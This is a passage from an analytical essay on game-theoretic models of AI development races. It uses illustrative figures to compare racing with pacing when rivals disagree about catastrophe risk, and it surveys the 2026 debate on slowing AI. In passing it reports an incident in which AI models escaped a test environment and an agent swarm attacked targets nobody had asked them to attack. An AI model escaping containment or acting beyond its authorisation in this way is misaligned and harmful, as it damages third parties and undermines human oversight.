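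When a model has only one probability, readers can easily miss the distinction between the probability the rivals use and the probability used to judge the outcome. Tan's planner, for example, judges deployment with the same probability of safety that appears in the rivals' payoffs.

Later race models have mostly studied other differences between players. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes a 2024 paper by Emery-Xu and others as examining incomplete information about rivals' capabilities. Developers could resolve that uncertainty by revealing what they can do, whereas the players who disagree about A already know each other's beliefs. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms may doubt that their rival is rational, but they all know how the danger rises with the technology. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a country that is behind learns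 about safety half as fast as the leader, which is a difference in ability rather than belief. The work by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, mentioned earlier, includes disagreement about harm, but between developers and regulators.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) cites the compute-subsidy model and calculates results for a 75% and a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. In both calculations, every lab acts on the true risk, so neither covers labs that act on an estimate of 25% when the true risk is 75%.

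*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) comes closer to the problem. It notes that states may differ in how strongly they believe in the risks, but assumes that states willing to negotiate a limit would probably agree that the danger is serious. This assumption leaves out a state that thinks the risk is small and would join only if its rival paid it to.

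## Racing or pacing in models with one agreed risk

Most formal models of AI races give every player the same estimate of the danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published as an article in 2016) set this pattern. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. All the teams agree that the winner's safety level is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. Suppose that capabilities also range from 0 to 1 and that losing is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If two teams know both capabilities, the risk is 67%, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead.

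Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, use this model to argue that racing can be inefficient. They find that a windfall clause agreed beforehand can guarantee full safety and still raise every team's expected payoff. In the case of the two teams that know each other's capabilities, each has a one-in-six chance of winning safely before they learn those capabilities. If a victory is worth 1, that chance is worth about 0.17. If they agree that the winner will give all its winnings to causes that each team values at 40% of a victory, neither has a reason to cut safety, and each can count on 0.4. But a team that thought cutting safety was harmless would value an even chance of winning at 0.5 and refuse to sign.

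The 2026 models are richer, but using them to show that a race is inefficient raises the same difficulty when a rival estimates a lower risk.

### A frontier and a safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. Each firm chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. The capability frontier is the leading firm's capability. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1.

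There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard, a chance of catastrophe per unit of time, which may grow as the frontier rises further above the threshold. A catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard comes from existing capability, so firms that pause above the threshold remain in danger until safety catches up.

A firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability advances at full speed, and shrinks at a rate β as its rival's does. Since α is larger than β, two racing firms both see their profits grow at α − β. If they instead advance together along the safety threshold, their profits grow at only g(α − β), but they face no risk. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to their growth rate. A 2% yearly chance of losing everything cancels 2% of yearly growth, so tied firms at the threshold do at least as well by pacing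 when:

effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The effective hazard is the constant hazard at which racing forever would be worth the same as under the actual hazard, which may rise.

A firm that slows down alone gives up more. Its rival keeps advancing, so it sacrifices growth at the rate (1 − g)α. This gives the model a higher cutoff and three regions:

| Effective hazard | Equilibrium when firms respond only to current positions |
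|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Both always racing, with no permanent pacing from a tie at the threshold |
| Between the two cutoffs | Either both always racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not both always racing |

In the middle region, both firms would prefer to pace, but if the leader expects its rival to race forever, slowing down would lose it the lead and gain only a short period of safety. In the top region, that short period is worth losing the lead. Under the pacing strategy, the firm behind goes at full speed until it catches up, while the leader may wait for it. Once they are level at the threshold, they advance together.

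### Two firms on opposite sides of the cutoff

The figures in the following example, and the calculations from them, are invented. Safety advances half as fast as capability can, so g is 0.5. With α at 0.08 and β at 0.04, the cutoffs are 2% and 4% a year. Both firms discount future profits at 6% a year, and the hazard is constant above the threshold. A puts it at 1% a year and B at 5%. Starting level at the threshold, each firm's future profits are worth the following multiples of its current annual profit:

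| | By A's estimate | By B's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 33.3 | 14.3 |
| Both pace | 25 | 25 |

A's estimate puts the firms in the region with only racing, and B's puts them in the region with only pacing. Both would do better by pacing if B is right, but not if A is right. The race therefore passes the own-belief Pareto test against equal pacing, and the belief-neutral test is inconclusive.

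Fudenberg and Koh prove their theorem for firms that share one hazard, but part of the argument still applies when the rivals disagree. A firm that races forever from a tie gets at least the value of the joint race, whatever its rival does. A prefers the joint race to pacing, so it won't keep pacing. Falling behind A would reduce B's profit without making the frontier any safer, so B races too. B would hold back only if it were ahead, and only until A caught up.

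B could still pay A to pace, since A needs at least 8.3 and B would give up to 10.7. But if B's estimate were 4%, the race would be worth 16.7 to B and 33.3 to A. Together, these equal the 50 available from pacing, so there would be no gain to share. The average of the two estimates would still be above the cutoff, at 2.5%. An average above the threshold was enough for a deal in the original running example, but it isn't here because the value of racing falls steeply at first as the hazard rises and then levels off. A judge who gives the two estimates equal weight should likewise average the values of racing, not the hazards. Each year without a catastrophe would be evidence for the lower estimate.

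Faster safety research could lead both rivals to the same verdict without changing either's estimate. If g rose above 0.75, the lower cutoff would fall below 1%, and A would prefer pacing too. Fudenberg and Koh prove more generally that faster safety progress favours pacing. Speeding up safety research seems a promising policy for rivals who can't settle their dispute about the hazard. But they would have to agree on how fast safety was advancing and where the threshold was. A firm that believed safety research was still ahead of its systems would see no present danger, even if it thought the hazard beyond the threshold was high.

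Firms already above the threshold can return to it only by pausing until safety catches up, with no growth and with the hazard still present. If A raises its estimate to 2.5% and B's is 5%, both would prefer to pace if they were at the threshold. But A would accept a joint pause of only up to about 2.8 years before it preferred an endless race, while B would accept about 10 years. If safety research were five years behind, A would want to race and B would want to pause.

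Secrecy also makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that develop models internally and deploy them only after a delay. Rivals can't see the models until then, so a firm can race and build a lead before its rival responds. With the same invented growth and discount rates, firms that agreed on a hazard of 2.5% could sustain pacing with a delay of nearly seven years, but at 2.1% the longest workable delay would be about 15 months. If the firms' estimates differed, the less worried firm would have more reason to cheat, so the longest workable delay would depend on its estimate. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track internal models could shorten the delay.

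Two firms can disagree about pacing even when they agree about the danger. Suppose both think the hazard starts at zero and rises by 0.12 percentage points for each year of racing. For a firm that discounts profits at 6% a year, the effective hazard is about 2.15%, so it prefers to pace. A firm that discounts at 10% gives less weight to the later, more dangerous years, so its effective hazard is about 1.4% and it prefers to race. A judge might dislike the second firm's impatience but couldn't correct it with evidence about AI.

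### Losses outside the two firms

All these values are the firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh say in a footnote that pacing would be easier to support if the firms counted social losses. A judge who counts those losses would also use a lower cutoff, even if the firms ignored them.

Suppose a catastrophe costs the public 100 times the two firms' combined annual profit at the time. With the figures above, the judge's cutoff falls from 2% to 0.4% a year. A's estimate of 1% and B's of 5% are now both above the cutoff, so pacing has the higher total by either estimate. If the public also gains from AI in ordinary years, and that gain is as large as the firms' profits and grows at the same rate, the cutoff is about 0.67%, still below A's estimate. But A would keep racing, because it still expects more profit from racing.

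### How many firms are too many

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues measure their critical market size, above which firms race at a loss, by the number of firms. When the same resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, and development becomes faster and more dangerous. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda says firms race because staying out wouldn't protect them from a catastrophe, which is also why they race in Tan's model.

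Whether the expected value is negative depends on the estimated risk. In a simplified example that doesn't reproduce the paper's equilibrium, achieving AGI is worth 100 to a firm if it goes well and −200 if it ends in catastrophe. If p is the probability of catastrophe, the expected value is 100 − 300p. A thinks each firm in the market adds 5 percentage points to p, and B thinks each adds 10.

| Number of firms | Value by A's estimate | Value by B's estimate |
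|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70 | 40 |
| 4 | 40 | −20 |
| 7 | −5 | −110 |

A would put the critical number of firms between six and seven, and B would put it between three and four. In a market of four firms, B would therefore think that nobody should want to win the race, while A would think the industry is profitable but carries some risk.

The disagreement also affects policy. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the danger reverses at the critical number of firms. In a small market, firms may use the extra resources to become safer. To reduce the risk in a market of four, a government that accepted A's estimate might therefore give the developers more computing power, while one that accepted B's might restrict it.

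The case for fewer firms depends less on who is right. In the example, going from four firms to two lowers the risk by 10 percentage points if A is right and by 20 if B is right. A government would still need to estimate the safety gain to decide whether it was worth the lost competition. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public AI project sometimes improves welfare, partly because private firms respond by taking more care.

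They find a similar benefit when one firm can credibly commit to going slowly. Its competitors then slow down as well, and everyone may gain. But the competitors respond this way only if they think safety is worth devoting resources to, so a rival that considered the danger negligible would have little reason to shift resources from speed to safety, however credible the commitment.

Competition can also make firms release AI too late. In Choi and colleagues' model, firms sometimes wait to learn from a rival's release. As the probability of an unsafe system rises, firms go from releasing too early to releasing too late. When the probability is high enough, they correctly release nothing in the first period. Two observers with different estimates of this probability could therefore disagree about whether firms in the same market are releasing AI too early or too late.

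Here, "too early" and "too late" are relative to the timing that would maximise the firms' joint profit. Choi and colleagues find that if a catastrophe would greatly harm society, total welfare is usually highest when no firm releases in the first period. In that case, a delay that reduces the firms' joint profit may benefit everyone else.

### A tragedy for those who doubt the danger

*The Tragedy of Productivity* makes a broader claim than these models. It defines a structural tragedy by five conditions that it calls necessary and sufficient:

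- There are several independent actors.
- Each has a choice between two actions, one of which harms the others.
- The harmful action is better for each actor whatever the others do.
- Everyone would be better off if all of them cooperated than if none did.
- An agreement to cooperate would be hard to enforce.

The paper classes AI development as a structural tragedy. It introduces a Tragedy Index, which scores how strongly each condition holds. It concludes that governing transformative AI is orders of magnitude harder than dealing with climate change, nuclear weapons or bank runs.

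An actor who discounts the risk of catastrophe can still meet the third condition, and low estimates of the risk make it easier to meet. But the fourth condition fails in the original running example because A prefers the race to equal pacing. If all five conditions are necessary, meeting the others well can't make up for this.

The race could be a tragedy for A if delay took less from the prize's value. A expects 45.5 from racing and half the delayed prize from equal pacing, so it would prefer equal pacing if the delayed prize were worth more than 91 instead of 80. It would still be tempted to break away, because going fast against a slow rival would give it 95. Even a rival that put the risk at zero would prefer equal pacing if the delayed prize were worth more than 96, because pacing would avoid the cost of going fast. So a race can be a tragedy for people who don't fear catastrophe, but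 only if they think delay would take little from the prize's value. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases or decide a military contest may think delay would take a great deal from it.

### Rivals who think they are playing different games

The AI race can be a prisoner's dilemma, as people often describe it, or a coordination game, depending on how large the players think the risk is. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual restraint to a race. In a coordination game, each player will hold back if it is confident that the other will too.

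Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) show this in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries choose between baseline and accelerated development. The country that builds AGI first gets F, and the other gets a smaller amount S. If they choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a lower chance, x. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c. Against a rival at baseline speed, accelerating therefore pays when:

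(0.5 − x)(F − S) > c

The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, but if c is larger, it is a coordination game. If its rival has already accelerated, a country always does better by accelerating too, because it will bear c either way.

If F is 100, S is 20 and x is 25%, accelerating against a slow rival gains 20. If c is the probability of catastrophe multiplied by a loss of 200, c equals that gain at a risk of 10%, and the game changes there from a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game. A puts the risk at 1%, which makes c 2, and so sees a prisoner's dilemma, while B puts it at 20%, which makes c 40, and sees a coordination game. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risks and benefits the same way, and they list differing perceptions as a limitation.

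In this one-round model, mutual restraint is better for both countries at any risk above zero. Even by A's estimate, each country gets 60 from restraint and 58 from racing. The race is therefore inefficient even when the countries disagree about the risk, but only because slowing down has no downside in the model. One of the countries is certain to build AGI, and F and S are just as large if both go slowly.

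The result can change in the repeated version of the model, where the countries also earn returns from ordinary AI in each round before AGI arrives. Suppose AGI has a one-in-five chance of arriving in each round, and that if both accelerate, each earns 2 more per round. They can expect four rounds of these returns, worth 8 in total. Mutual restraint is therefore better only if c is above 8, which means a risk above 4%. A would again prefer the race.

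*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post from August 2026, reaches a similar result from the payoffs for winning, losing and doom. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get zero. If one builds it, that side wins W unless it loses control of its AI, in which case both sides suffer doom, which is worth −D. The other side loses W if the builder succeeds. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. A side will be content to hold back alongside its rival when:

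p > W / (W + D)

The crossover probability of doom is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Two rivals could therefore agree on the probability of doom and still think they are playing different games, because one thinks doom is worse or victory less valuable. The post uses the formula to dispute a commentator's claim that mutual restraint can't work unless people put the chance of doom far above one half.

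The post's main version assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good. A race with no chance of doom would then be worth zero on average, so any chance of doom makes racing worse than mutual restraint. If losing is less bad, a very low estimated chance of doom produces a third game, deadlock, in which both sides prefer the race to mutual restraint. The table below applies the post's formulas with W at 100 and D at 900, alongside the other examples.

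| Example | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original running example | Below 3.2% | 3.2% to 19.3% | 19.3% to 96% |
| Abraham and colleagues, one round | Never | Below 10% | Above 10% |
| The post, losing costs 100 | Never | Below 10% | Above 10% |
| The post, losing costs 50 | Below 2.7% | 2.7% to 10% | Above 10% |

A and B see different games in every row. The boundaries depend on invented payoffs, so the 10% figure is not an estimate of when real governments would begin to cooperate.

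Katzke and Futerman (2025) try to rule out such a wide disagreement. They argue that the assumptions behind an American race to superintelligence also imply that the race is extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and states put survival first, a race would raise the risks of great power conflict, of losing control of the systems and of undermining liberal democracy. They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for a coordination game. The argument is most convincing about conflict, since a state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to attack first. It is weaker about loss of control, because a government can consistently believe both that superintelligence would be decisive and that its own engineers could control it.

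*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, argues that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interests under certain conditions. It treats whether those conditions currently hold as a separate question. In a race between A and B, they may hold for one state but not the other.

An agreement that works in one of these games may fail in another. According to the post, a treaty in a coordination game strictly needs no enforcement, because neither side wants to break it, and the hard part is verification. But if A in the running example put the risk at 5%, it would prefer equal pacing to the race and still be tempted to break the agreement. Going fast while B went slow would give A 83 instead of 40, so deterring it would take a penalty of more than 43. Inspections without penalties would satisfy B but leave A free to cheat. At its original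 risk estimate of 1%, A would need a payment as well as the threat of a penalty.

So far each rival has known the other's estimate, but mistakes about it could be harmful. If B assumed that A shared its 20% estimate, B might slow down first to show good faith, expecting A to follow. A would keep racing, and B's expected payoff would fall from −2 to −40. If A assumed that B shared its 1% estimate, A would expect B to cheat on any agreement, even though B has no wish to race ahead of a slow rival, and might dismiss a sincere offer as a trick.

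## The 2026 dispute over slowing AI and whose estimates count

A and B know each other's estimates, but the companies and governments that argued in 2026 about slowing AI knew less about each other's. Some leaders had published a probability of catastrophe, others had only described their worries, and the published accounts of the talks between Washington and Beijing contain no figures.

### Who wanted to slow down

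In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter to the US government. They wrote that companies might soon automate AI research and that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They asked the government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company (Gold, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026).

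In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly. Amodei's reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research and that, in the OpenAI incident, a swarm of agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordinating with authoritarian governments.

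Altman agreed and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk also agreed, but said research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Meta had declined to comment on the July letter, Gold reports, although Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed it.

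President Trump refused to slow down, replying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that at a summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump opposed any global regulation of AI and called the technology "almost completely good", but added that people had to watch it carefully.

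The two governments did agree to talk. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", its preferred term for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Stan's *'Always under human control'* (2026) summarises the Chinese account, which described continuing an AI dialogue and jointly preventing misuse.

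The US and Chinese accounts of the November meeting also differ, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) shows. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported Xi's more general call to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. VOA notes that no written statement included the military agreement. None of these accounts mentions an agreement to slow AI development.

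Outsiders can only infer China's estimate of the risk, so a judge who assigned B's 20% to Beijing would be guessing. A government might call for human control because it feared catastrophe, or because it wanted a larger role in setting international rules or fewer restrictions on the chips it can buy. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that Washington had moved to tighten those restrictions only days before the November summit.

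Trump's refusal doesn't reveal an estimate of the risk either, since he might think the risk is small or care a great deal about winning. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reports that he has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, which suggests a low estimate but doesn't give a number.

### The probabilities people have stated

Several people and groups have estimated the chance of catastrophe. Musk gave his estimate at a conference, Amodei at an event held by the news outlet Axios, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, in a BBC interview. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) with subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range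 questions. Yahoo News and YouGov polled the American public.

| Who answered | When | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | March 2024 | AI ends humanity | 10–20% |
| Hinton | December 2024 | AI causes human extinction within 30 years | 10–20% |
| Amodei | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| AI researchers | Late 2023 | AI causes human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Median 5% |
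| AI researchers | Late 2023 | The same, because people fail to control AI | Median 10% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | AI kills at least 10% of people within a five-year period by 2100 | Median 12% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI kills at least 10% of people within a five-year period by 2100 | Median 2.1% |
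| US public | October 2025 | AI destroys humanity someday | 53% call it at least somewhat likely |

Altman and Hassabis have said that the risk is above zero without giving a figure.

The public's 53% is a share of people, so it can't be averaged with the other answers. The researchers' two answers also aren't quite consistent. Failing to control AI is only one way it could cause extinction or disempowerment, yet the median was higher for that narrower event. Different researchers answered the two questions, which may explain some of the gap. Still, a judge shouldn't rely on differences of a few percentage points between such figures, which is a problem in the running example because the threshold is only 3.2%.

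The probability and the loss also have to be for the same event. Both of the tournament's extinction estimates are below 3.2%, so a judge who kept the example's loss of 200 per rival would let the race continue. But if each rival's loss from extinction were more than about 2,055, pacing would be better even at a probability of 0.38%. The estimates for the deaths of 10% of people are higher, but the loss is smaller, so a judge who combined those probabilities with the loss from extinction would exaggerate the case for pacing.

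Most of these figures also aren't conditional on what the rivals do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI development carries a fixed probability of disaster, because developers' choices change the risk. A judge comparing racing with pacing needs a probability of disaster for each.

In the running example, pacing carries no risk. Suppose instead that it leaves a risk of z. The total from pacing is then 80 − 480z, and pacing beats racing only when:

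p > 3.2% + 0.96z

Someone who puts the risk at 20% whether the rivals race or pace should prefer to race, because racing totals −4 and pacing totals −16. Someone who puts it at 4% if they race and zero if they pace should prefer to pace. So someone who gives a higher estimate of the risk can have a weaker case for slowing down. Amodei argues that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk, and that claim supports pacing more directly than his 25% estimate does.

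### Which estimates to admit

If the judge admits every stated estimate, the belief-neutral criterion will rarely settle anything important. Even without the poll, the estimates in the table range from 0.38% to 25%, and some people put the risk at zero. If zero is included, no slowdown that requires the rivals to give anything up can pass. People can state any probability without penalty, so one stubborn optimist, or one developer pretending to be an optimist, could block a verdict indefinitely.

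The set can also be too narrow. If it extends only from the lowest opinion to the highest, it leaves no margin for the possibility that everyone's estimate is too low or too high. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%, so any weighted average of the two groups' estimates would have been below 9%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. One surprise doesn't prove that a forecast was unreasonable, but the participants also underestimated progress on other benchmarks.

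Forecasting records offer one way to weight the estimates. The experts gave the medal 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. A judge who had trusted both groups equally, and treated the medal as the only test, would now give the experts about 79% of the weight. The judge's average estimate of the probability of extinction would rise from 1.7% to 2.4%. But someone who forecasts progress in mathematics well may still predict poorly whether people will lose control of AI, or whether they will notice in time to stop it.

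Incident data is more directly relevant. Suppose A and B agree that an incident is three times as likely if the race is heading for catastrophe as otherwise. By Bayes' rule, each should triple its odds of catastrophe after such an incident. A's estimate would rise from 1% to 2.9%, and B's from 20% to 43%. The gap would widen, and the estimates would still be on opposite sides of the threshold. If the incident were four times as likely instead, the estimates would rise to 3.9% and 50%, and both rivals would favor equal pacing. Evidence can therefore produce a verdict without bringing the rivals' estimates closer together.

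Rivals have difficulty agreeing on how much an incident should change their estimates. Amodei warns against treating the OpenAI attack as one company's failure, and says that similar but less severe incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. But someone who blames the attack on a badly built test environment may hardly change their estimate. Rivals would do better to agree beforehand which incidents should raise their estimates, and by how much. The channel between Washington and Beijing could help. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent describes it as a way for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents, and expects them to exchange methods for testing models before release.

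Independent evaluators could make the evidence more trustworthy. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. The evaluators would check whether a company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models. By November, Anthropic had begun working with some. However, evaluators can more easily observe what a company does than judge how dangerous it is. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi doubts that careful practice of the kind Amodei describes would be enough. He and Amodei could accept every finding in an evaluator's report and still disagree about the risk.

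The evidence gives little reason to expect that longer discussion would produce agreement. Participants in the 2022 tournament had months to exchange arguments and rewards for persuading each other, but the experts' and superforecasters' estimates stayed far apart. Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, then brought together 22 people with especially different views. After about eight weeks of reading and discussion, neither the worried group nor the sceptical group had changed its estimates much. Their median probabilities of an existential catastrophe by 2100 were 20% and 0.12%, respectively.

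These were small groups of people, many of whom already had firm opinions, so the result may not apply to governments. But it suggests that ignorance of the other side's arguments isn't the main cause of the dispute. Averaging the estimates doesn't settle it either, because the result depends on the method. With equal weights, the linear average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, which is above the threshold, while the geometric average of the odds gives 1.7%, which is below it.

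### Whether the supporters of pacing agree

People can support the same proposal for different reasons without their agreement being spurious. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented on the July letter that humanity must coordinate to survive a race towards runaway AI progress, while Dawn Song of Meta pointed to evidence that AI agents can find and exploit software flaws. Fear of losing control of AI and fear of cyberattacks are compatible, unlike the two groups' expectations of Mongin's bridge. A shared belief that both dangers are serious would support both signatures, as well as Altman's reason, which Gold reports as giving society time to harden itself against new capabilities.

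Some signatories are less sure about slowing down. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't become excessive.

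In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the same blogger, thezvi, praises the letter's wording for letting such people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks.

The running example shows why people who disagree about pacing might still agree to prepare for it. Suppose the tools cost the two rivals 2 in total, and they will learn before racing whether p is 1% or 20%. If p is 20%, the tools let them pace and receive 80 instead of −4. The tools are therefore worth buying for anyone who thinks the chance of learning that B is right exceeds 2.4%, which could include someone fairly confident in A's view. This assumes that a clear warning would arrive before the catastrophe, and many of the signatories seem least sure of that.

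The executives' agreement is looser. Amodei wants companies to improve their models more slowly, whereas Musk expects them to continue their research but hold back some results. Musk's version could undermine Amodei's, because hidden leads make pacing harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Even if the two men agreed about the risk, they would still be describing different policies. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* also cautions that neither Altman's statement nor Musk's fully endorses Amodei's plan.

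Commercial motives are another possible reason for agreement. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Fudenberg and Koh report that other critics expect government intervention to protect established firms and their profits. These motives give a judge a reason not to count a company's support for slowing AI as independent evidence of danger. They don't show that its stated fear is false, because a company can fear catastrophe and also like a policy that preserves its lead.

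Agreement to pace would be spurious if each side supported it because it expected to come out ahead. In another invented variant of the running example, slow rivals compete for the whole delayed prize of 80 instead of splitting it. A and B agree that racing carries a 2% risk and gives each an even chance of winning. But each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning a slow contest, A because it is ahead and B because it expects to catch up. Both want to slow down because each values pacing at 56 and racing at 43. Yet at the 2% risk they agree on, the combined value to both rivals is 86 if they race and only 80 if they pace.

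If both rivals put the risk of catastrophe at 2%, no shared view of who would win the slow contest makes both prefer it. If both put the risk above 3.2%, even odds of winning the slow contest would be enough. The agreement to slow down would pass the no-betting test, which allows any shared belief, but fail Qu's belief-consistent test, which keeps the 2% they agree on. Rivals whose hopes of winning contradict each other could therefore both support slowing down because they fear catastrophe, but only if they really have that fear.

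### A slowdown that preserves a lead

Amodei doesn't want the United States to lose its lead because of a slowdown. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restrictions on China's access to advanced chips and stronger protection against model theft. In his November essay, he opposes a complete pause, partly to keep authoritarian states from building advanced AI first. Anthropic has also argued that the United States is most likely to succeed in engaging China on safety if the United States keeps its advantage in computing power.

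These terms would make pacing less attractive to China. Suppose an agreement gives the leading rival 60 of the delayed prize and the other 20. A lagging rival with an even chance of winning a race will prefer the agreement only if it puts p above 11.2%, compared with 3.2% for an equal split. If its chance of winning is only 30%, the threshold falls to about 3.5%. Chip restrictions might therefore make China more willing to accept a smaller share, by reducing its chance of winning a race.

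They might also convince China that safety is a pretext. According to Alberto, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The newspaper was reacting to the proposal's terms, and someone judging the race can't infer from its reaction how dangerous Beijing thinks AI is.

Americans who back pacing could do so because they believe that racing is dangerous, that slowing down would make it safer, and that the United States would stay ahead. Beijing would need to think the danger high enough to justify accepting second place, or receive better terms. Trump rejects even the claim that racing is dangerous. Under the own-belief Pareto test, moving to equal pacing isn't an improvement for a government that prefers the race, however many scientists and executives support the change.

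### People who bear the risk without racing

An AI catastrophe would also harm people who have no say over how fast the developers go. Amodei writes that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that pacing would allow more time for public debate. The American public seems receptive, since 63% of respondents in a February 2026 Pew survey said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. In November, US Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, VOA reports.

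People outside the US and China can't vote for Congress, and their governments aren't parties to the US–China dialogue. Christian Ryan, an Anthropic employee who commented on the July letter as a foreign national, saw an American-supported effort as vital to everyone's prosperity, but supporting an effort led by Washington doesn't give people in other countries a vote on its terms.

People outside the race may also gain from AI, so counting them doesn't automatically favor caution. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In an invented extension of the running example, outsiders gain 200 in total if AI arrives promptly and safely, gain 160 if pacing delays it, and lose 6,000 in a catastrophe. Racing is then worth 296 − 6,700p to everyone together, and pacing 240. The threshold above which pacing is better falls from 3.2% to about 0.84%.

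| Estimate of p | Racing, rivals only | Pacing, rivals only | Racing, everyone | Pacing, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's 1% | 91 | 80 | 229 | 240 |
| B's 20% | −4 | 80 | −1,044 | 240 |
| An outsider's 0.38% | 94.1 | 80 | 270.5 | 240 |

The first two rows show that counting outsiders' losses can produce a verdict where there was none. With those losses counted, pacing is better by both rivals' estimates, so the race is belief-neutral inferior to it. A would still choose to race, because its own payoffs haven't changed.

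In the last row, the judge also counts outsiders' beliefs. An outsider who puts the risk at 0.38% thinks the race is better for everyone, so including that estimate removes the verdict. Under the belief-neutral criterion, adding beliefs makes a verdict harder to reach, even if most of the outsiders are very worried. A judge who averages estimates would respond differently. If both rivals put the risk at 1% and the public put it at 10%, their equally weighted average would be 4%, enough to reject the race even when counting only the rivals' payoffs.

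The own-belief Pareto test gives outsiders still more power, since any one of them could veto a change. Most Americans may want slower progress, but the 2% who want faster progress could block pacing, just as the worried majority could block a move from pacing to racing, so whichever option was already in place would stay in place. This would be a strange way for a country to decide how much danger to accept, though it may be tolerable in a contract between two people.

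A natural compromise would count outsiders' interests in full but hold everyone's estimates to the same standards, including those of developers, who know more about the technology but have more to gain from underestimating the danger.

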